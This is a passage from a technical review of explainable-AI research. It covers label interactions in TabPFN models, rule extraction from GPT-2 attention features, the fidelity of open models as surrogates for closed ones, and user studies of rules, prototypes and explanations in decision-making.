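In the simplest kind of vote, the features alone determine each row's weight. If three neighbouring houses have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, raising the first house's sale price by 10 always raises the estimate by 5, whatever the other two sold for. A model could instead give a high price more weight when nearby prices are also high. *The Standardization Trap* (Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan, 2026) tested for such effects in five tabular models that predict numbers.

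Nguyen and colleagues measured how the influence of one label changes when another label changes. Ordinary derivatives can mislead here because the software rescales all labels to a fixed mean and spread before the network receives them. The derivatives also reflect how the network would respond to labels it can never receive, so a model with fixed weights could appear to adapt them. They therefore designed measures that depend only on labels the network can receive. One of these measures also rules out models that transform each label separately, for instance by damping extreme prices, and then add up the results.

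In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, one label changed the influence of others. These interactions accounted for an average of 63% of the measured departure from fixed weights. On two datasets, the share was at least 29% for every query to a trained model and at most 3.4% for untrained copies, so the interactions seem to come from training. Fixed weights were still a useful approximation, explaining a median of 72% of the variation in predictions when Nguyen and colleagues redrew the labels from the same task.

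This does not refute the vote found in TabPFNv2, because that rule takes new attention weights from the network for each table, and the network may already have used the labels to set them. But it means the vote leaves out how the weights arise, which is an important part of the calculation.

Nguyen and colleagues also traced where the interaction occurs. When they blocked derivatives through the attention scores, the measured interaction fell by 85% on average, while the predictions did not change. Most of the interaction therefore passes through those scores, but the test cannot show whether good predictions require it. To find out, researchers would have to remove the interaction from the calculation itself and measure any loss of accuracy.

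Findings about one version of a model may not apply to the next. In TabPFNv2, the vote was spread over all six attention heads at layer 9, and erasing the most important head lowered the score by only 3.9 points on average. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied the later TabPFN-2.5 and found that one head dominated the others at its peak layer.

### Rules for attention features in GPT-2

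Researchers can also derive rules directly from a model's weights, as the oldest extraction methods did for single neurons. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) does this for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Its rules explain features, which are recurring patterns in the model's internal vectors. The features were found with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite each vector as a sum of a few patterns from a long list.

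People usually interpret such a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Friedman and colleagues instead looked for three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one token (a word or part of a word) follows another, possibly with a gap, as in "If … then".
- An absence rule suppresses the feature when a certain other token is present.
- A counting rule makes the activation depend on how often something occurs. One feature was usually more active when "games" appeared several times.

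The rules follow from two scores. For an input feature k at an earlier token and an input feature q at the current token, they are

value score(k) = dₖᵀ W_Vᵀ u

attention score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dₖ.

dₖ and d_q are the vectors of the two input features, u is the vector of the feature to be explained, and the W's are the attention head's learned weight matrices. The value score measures how much k raises this feature's activation if the head attends to k. The attention score measures how strongly q makes the head attend to k. The explained feature's activation is roughly the sum of attention × value over all tokens so far, or 0 if the sum is negative.

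Absence rules arise because attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others. One feature in GPT-2 activates at the end of web addresses, on the pattern "://" followed by "com", but "twitter" suppresses it. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that "://" has a value of 0.12 and receives 75% of the attention, and the remaining tokens have a value of 0. The activation is 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.09. If "twitter" then receives 60% of the attention, leaving 30% for "://", and has a value of −0.01, the activation falls to 0.3 × 0.12 − 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.03. Lost attention causes most of the drop, and the negative value causes the rest.

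Activating examples are a poor way to discover such a rule. A reader who sees only web addresses among the strongest examples concludes that the feature detects web addresses. Addresses with "twitter" suppress the feature, so they are missing from the list and the reader doesn't learn of the exception. The weights show it, because "twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" and a negative value score.

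There are about 604 million possible pairs of input features, so Friedman and colleagues considered only 10,000. They took the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 features with the highest attention scores. They then ranked these pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by estimating from a few texts how much each pair affected the activation. The resulting skip-gram description predicts that a feature is active if at least one of the selected pairs occurs in the text.

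Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Ranking by estimated effect found more of the active cases with fewer rules (higher recall), but more of its positive predictions were wrong (lower precision). The F₁ score was generally lower in later layers, where descriptions also needed more rules. One possible reason is that the input features are imperfect units of description.

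The test was a weak check of precision because it used the texts that activated each feature most strongly and random texts that did not activate it. A random text rarely contains a web address with "twitter", so a rule that ignores the exception would score almost as well as one that includes it.

Friedman and colleagues found possible absence rules for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer and for a larger share in later layers. They tested the first-layer rules by adding one to four copies of the suppressing token to the start of texts that matched a skip-gram rule. The average activation fell further with each copy, as expected from the weights. This supports the rules as explanations of the internal features, but they did not measure whether the model's next word changed.

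### Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

Researchers cannot intervene on the internal numbers of most commercial language models because they lack the necessary access. They could study an open model instead and assume the closed one works similarly. *Surrogate Fidelity* tested this assumption with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The models, which include GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are far less capable than those of late 2026.

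The main test used 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages. For each question, the researchers recorded the log-odds, ln(P(yes)/P(no)), then removed one sentence at a time. A sentence's attribution is how far the log-odds fell when it was removed. If they fall from 2.0 to 0.5, the attribution is 1.5. The researchers repeated the test with single words.

Fidelity here is the squared correlation between two models' numbers, not the share of matching outputs. The table shows the median over pairs of models. The three comparisons of mechanisms include only open models.

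| Level | What is compared | Removing sentences | Removing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | log-odds | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Attribution | change in log-odds | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Mechanism | attention | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Mechanism | size of the internal change | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Mechanism | direction of the internal change | 0.201 | 0.019 |
| Cross-level | one model's attention, another's attributions | 0.002 | 0.002 |

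Two models can attend to the same sentences and still respond differently when one of those sentences is removed. A sentence's attribution equals the size of the change that its removal causes in the model's final internal vector, multiplied by how far that change points towards "yes" or "no". If removing a sentence causes a change of size 10 in two models, with alignments of 0.3 and −0.1 (full alignment is 1), the attributions are 3 and −1. In the study, the size of the change was mostly similar across models, but its direction was not.

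Random variation explains little of the disagreement, because repeated measurements on the same models had a squared correlation of at least 0.913 for attributions.

The gap between prediction and attribution partly reflects how the researchers pooled the questions. Models mostly agree on which answers are "yes" and which are "no", and this alone produces a high correlation between their predictions across all questions. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the median correlation was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. For "no", the medians were 0.407 and 0.429. When the researchers kept only questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed considerably more than predictions did. Researchers therefore have to measure agreement in predictions and attributions separately.

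These results can show when an open model is useful for finding the evidence a closed one relies on, but not whether the two share a particular internal mechanism, because removing sentences intervenes only on the input. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words and 29% for chance. On the remaining questions, it succeeded only 47% of the time. Selecting the questions where Qwen was most confident did not improve its success rate.

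## Experiments with people who are shown examples or rules

A surrogate can match a model's outputs, and even its internal workings, and still be of little use to the person who reads it. Researchers therefore have to test on people whether an explanation helps. In some experiments, participants predict the model's output. In others, they try to spot the model's errors or use the model to help them make decisions. In many, participants also report how well they feel they understand the model.

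Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on the others. A loan officer who learns the lender's two-part rule about income and debt can predict the lender's model correctly for nine of the ten applicants. The officer correctly predicts that the model will refuse E, but the rule doesn't show that this refusal is a mistake. An officer who always follows the model makes eight correct decisions out of ten, with or without the rule, but may feel more confident after learning it. An officer who learned the district rule instead would predict the model's outputs just as well but be wrong about what the model uses.

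### Predicting a model's output

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested surrogate rules with 340 online participants. They trained small neural networks to sort wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six features. Some participants saw a surrogate decision tree, some saw the weights of a linear surrogate, and others saw a random mixture of the two. Each participant predicted the network's output in 40 trials and was told the right answer after each one. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others.

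With the tree in view, participants correctly predicted 78.7% of the network's outputs for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. With the tree hidden, they predicted 63.9% correctly for both, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had chosen cases so that each tree matched the network 90% of the time, so participants would have scored 90% by following it exactly. Departing from the tree, by mistake or on purpose, therefore lowered their accuracy at least as much as the tree's own errors did.

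The same people had seen the tree in other trials, so the gap of 11 to 15 points measures how much harder it is to remember a tree than to read one. It does not measure how people would do without ever having had an explanation. Participants who saw weights had no significant gap. They did better than the tree group on wine when the explanation was hidden (72.3% against 63.9%), but worse on mushrooms when it was visible (65.6% against 78.7%). Rawshan and colleagues suggest this is partly because the mushroom data are less linear.

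Participants also had to change one feature so that the network's output would switch. For wine, they succeeded in 26.8% of trials with rules and 43.6% with weights. Those with rules made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past a threshold they remembered. Such a small change may not switch the model's output if the surrogate's boundary is slightly off, as with the staircase surrogate of the lender's formula.

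In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared rules directly with examples. Their 45 participants imagined they had diabetes and received advice from a fictitious system to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw rules stating the threshold at which the advice would change. Another saw two similar past situations, one on each side of that threshold, and a third saw no explanation. After 18 practice cases, participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations and named the factor that decided it. Rules had a small positive effect on understanding. The researchers had expected rules to work better than examples, because people who see only examples have to work out the threshold themselves.

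In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 25 people saw prototypes of the situations in which a simulated racing car took each action, and another 25 saw no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate where the car would fail. In some cases, participants slightly preferred prototypes that people had picked by hand.

MMD-critic's pilot study tested whether people also need criticisms, which neither experiment above did. According to a referee's report published by NeurIPS, the study concluded that people performed best when they had both prototypes and criticisms. The MMD-critic paper presents this as evidence that the selected examples help people understand and reason about data. The result is only weak support for adding criticisms, because a pilot is better suited to trying out a procedure than to measuring the size of an effect.

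### How large a tree people can read

In *Rules or Weights?*, accuracy did not differ significantly between trees with two levels and trees with three. Such trees contain at most four and eight rules respectively, so the comparison covers a narrow range. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues, in which larger explanations, repeated variables and more separate ideas made the 100 participants slower and less satisfied. The two results are compatible, because people may take longer over a larger explanation and still reach the right answer.

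There is much less evidence about trees large enough to copy a complicated model closely. Di Castro and Bertini (2019), in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, built a tool that displays a surrogate tree next to a table of its rules and lets people collapse branches. On credit-risk data, a tree with 353 nodes had 100% fidelity to a nearest-neighbour model, and one with 111 nodes had 94% fidelity.

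Five people with extensive experience of machine learning tried the tool. They correctly answered every practice question about a small dataset of flowers. Two of them then spent almost an hour on the credit data and drew many conclusions about how its features related to the output. The study did not compare the tool with a plain list of rules, so it shows only that trained people can learn something from a large tree given enough time.

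### Whether a more correct explanation helps

If people misread or forget explanations, a small improvement in faithfulness may make no difference to them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 participants and a simulated AI that sorted artificial time series into two classes. The explanations highlighted part of each series and were neither rules nor prototypes. The experiment is still useful here because the researchers knew exactly which part the AI used, so they could set the overlap between that part and the highlighted one at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

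After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's output in 20 more trials. They did worse when explanation correctness was 70% or 55% than when it was 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance.

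Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI had used. They were in the same position as the loan officer with the district rule. A prediction test can therefore overestimate how well people understand a model, just as a fidelity score can overestimate how well a surrogate explains the model.

### Judging prototype networks

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether the matches shown by prototype networks such as ProtoPNet help people recognise errors. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 online participants, covering four explanation methods. Most of the photographs showed birds, which few non-experts can identify, and they hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

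In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to identify the correct species.

| Measure | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people believed | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Right species chosen out of four (guessing: 25%) | 54.5% | 33.8% |

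ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. The full tree had 511 decision nodes, which overwhelmed people in trial runs, so participants made only the last two decisions themselves. They answered 86.5% of questions about a simple practice tree correctly, so confusion about how decision trees work probably does not explain the low scores.

Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute the belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already assumes. The evidence is stronger for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet, whose 53.6% is not statistically distinguishable from chance. The study also had no group without explanations, because people who saw neither an explanation nor a species name would have had nothing to judge. It therefore shows that the explanations failed to expose many errors, but not how much they increased people's belief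 in the wrong predictions.

Two years later, a second team, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), reported much better results in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They compared six prototype networks and one method for finding visual concepts, using photographs of birds, cars and animals such as cats and wolves. Online participants judged whether each prototype showed a relevant part of its subject and whether it resembled the part of the new photograph that the network had matched with it. Participants also predicted the output of five of the networks.

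| Network | Prototypes judged good | Matches judged similar | Outputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |

Participants could predict ProtoPNet's output almost perfectly, even though most of its matches did not look similar to them, because the task let them rely on class numbers. They saw the ten most active prototypes, each with its class number and a confidence score. If eight of the ten were labeled 3, a participant could answer "3" without looking at the bird images. ProtoPool's prototypes belong to several classes, so participants saw three class numbers for each one, and their accuracy fell to 48.8%.

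The researchers also used only photographs for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the full network's output. On the bird data, this was true of 12% of ProtoPool's predictions. The 96% for ProtoPNet therefore shows that people can follow how its prototypes add up to a prediction when ten are enough. It does not show whether people can tell when the prediction is wrong, which *HIVE* tested.

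Davoodi and colleagues criticise *HIVE* for hiding the activation scores, asking for fine-grained ratings and marking prototypes with rectangles that can include irrelevant areas. In their own study, they outlined the active area more closely and asked simpler questions. Yet both studies found that the models' similarity scores matched people's judgements poorly. In *HIVE*, the correlation between people's similarity ratings and ProtoTree's scores was only 0.06, and ProtoPNet's scores had no significant relationship with people's ratings either. The photographs contained no crafted noise or planted compression marks, so the mismatch that Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated also occurs with ordinary photographs.

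### Making decisions with the model's help

In a second experiment with 45 other people, van der Waa and colleagues made the insulin system give some wrong advice. For example, the correct dose was higher above 26 °C, but the system used a threshold of 31 °C. A rule that states the system's threshold is faithful to the system, but a patient who follows it at 28 °C may take the wrong dose. During practice, the advice was wrong in 6 of 18 cases, and participants learned the correct answer each time.

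Neither rules nor examples led to better decisions than no explanation. Both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. The researchers had expected this of examples, which illustrate past successes, but not of rules. The researchers suggest that both kinds of explanation describe a single decision without giving the reasons behind it, so people cannot judge whether the advice makes sense.

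Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, ran a larger experiment on loans. Their 288 participants each approved or rejected eight real applications after eight practice cases, with a small bonus for every correct decision. One group had no AI help, and another saw a random forest's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy. The other four groups also saw a different type of explanation each: the three most similar past applications, an Anchors rule with its precision and coverage, the contribution of each feature, or three counterfactuals.

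The forest was right in only five of the eight cases, so people who spotted its errors could have done much better than people who always agreed with it. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the six groups. People followed the forest's predictions clearly more often when its stated confidence was high. Counterfactuals came closest to a significant improvement in accuracy (p = 0.015, against a planned threshold of 0.01), but participants found them harder to understand than feature contributions.

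Rules did not improve decisions in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), a study of software that forecasts how a business process will turn out. Participants made four decisions before and after they saw an explanation. When the explanation consisted of rules, the average number of correct decisions was 2.27 before and 2.23 after, but participants became more confident in their decisions.

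Rules did not measurably improve decisions in any of the three experiments, nor did examples in the two that included them. The results conflict on whether either style makes people follow advice more often. The insulin experiment suggests that both do, but the effects of explanation style that Cau and Spano highlight in the loan experiment came from counterfactuals. One possible reason for the difference is that everyone who saw an explanation in the loan experiment also saw the model's confidence, which gave them another basis for deciding whether to trust it.

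### Feeling that one understands

Ratings of explanations are often more favourable than measures of what people do with them. *Example and Feature importance-based Explanations for Black-box Machine Learning Models* (Adhikari, 2018) introduced LEAFAGE, which explains a prediction with similar training examples and the importance of each feature. In a user study, examples did significantly better than feature importance or no explanation on transparency, sufficiency of information, competence and confidence. Acceptance did not differ significantly between explanation types, which does not fit well with the finding that examples persuade people to follow advice.

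Participants in *HIVE* rated their understanding at 3.8 on average after the task, where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good". The average fell to 3.5 after they saw their scores. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks, so many participants would accept that loss, even though its explanations often didn't help them recognize when it was wrong.

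By contrast, the prototypes of the racing car helped people anticipate failures without making them more confident overall. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings correlated with their ability to predict the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. Outside the laboratory, users rarely know whether an explanation is correct, so they cannot tell whether their sense of understanding is reliable.

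### How the experiments were set up

The comparison that each experiment makes determines what its result means:

| Experiment | People per group | Source of the explanations | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Waa and colleagues | 15 on average | written by the researchers | no explanation |
| Cau and Spano | 48 on average | Anchors, nearest examples and other methods | no explanation, and no AI |
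| Rawshan and colleagues | at least 20 | surrogates of trained networks | the same people with the explanation hidden |
| Kim, Meister and colleagues | 50 | simplified displays from trained networks | guessing |
| Baer and colleagues | about 50 | built to a set level of correctness | less correct explanations |

Comparing people's scores with chance is informative only if they cannot do the task without learning about the network. In *ProDG* (2026), which generates pictures as prototypes, participants chose which of two explanations matched a photograph. One came from the classes that the network activated most strongly and the other from random classes. People did significantly better than chance on everyday objects, but someone can match a dog with pictures of dogs just by recognizing the animal. Baer and colleagues chose artificial time series to rule out this kind of shortcut.

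Explanations written by researchers make it easier to compare styles fairly. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study with 24 participants, used mock-ups of heatmaps, concepts and prototypes for the same reason. But such explanations can be clearer than those real methods produce. The insulin rules always named the single relevant factor, whereas an Anchors rule can contain nine conditions.

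Participants were mostly lay people. Those in the loan experiment rated their experience with loan approval at 1.83 out of 5. Van der Waa and colleagues excluded people with diabetes because patients differ in what they know and believe about the disease. Experts might notice that a rule or a match makes no medical sense, or they might ignore the explanation and rely on their own judgement. But some samples were more capable than typical users. Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension test, almost as many as they kept, so their results come from people who could already read the explanations.

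Small groups also make it harder to rule out a benefit when an experiment finds none. Cau and Spano chose their sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small benefit of rules or examples. The insulin experiment had about 15 people per group, so it could have missed a considerably larger one.
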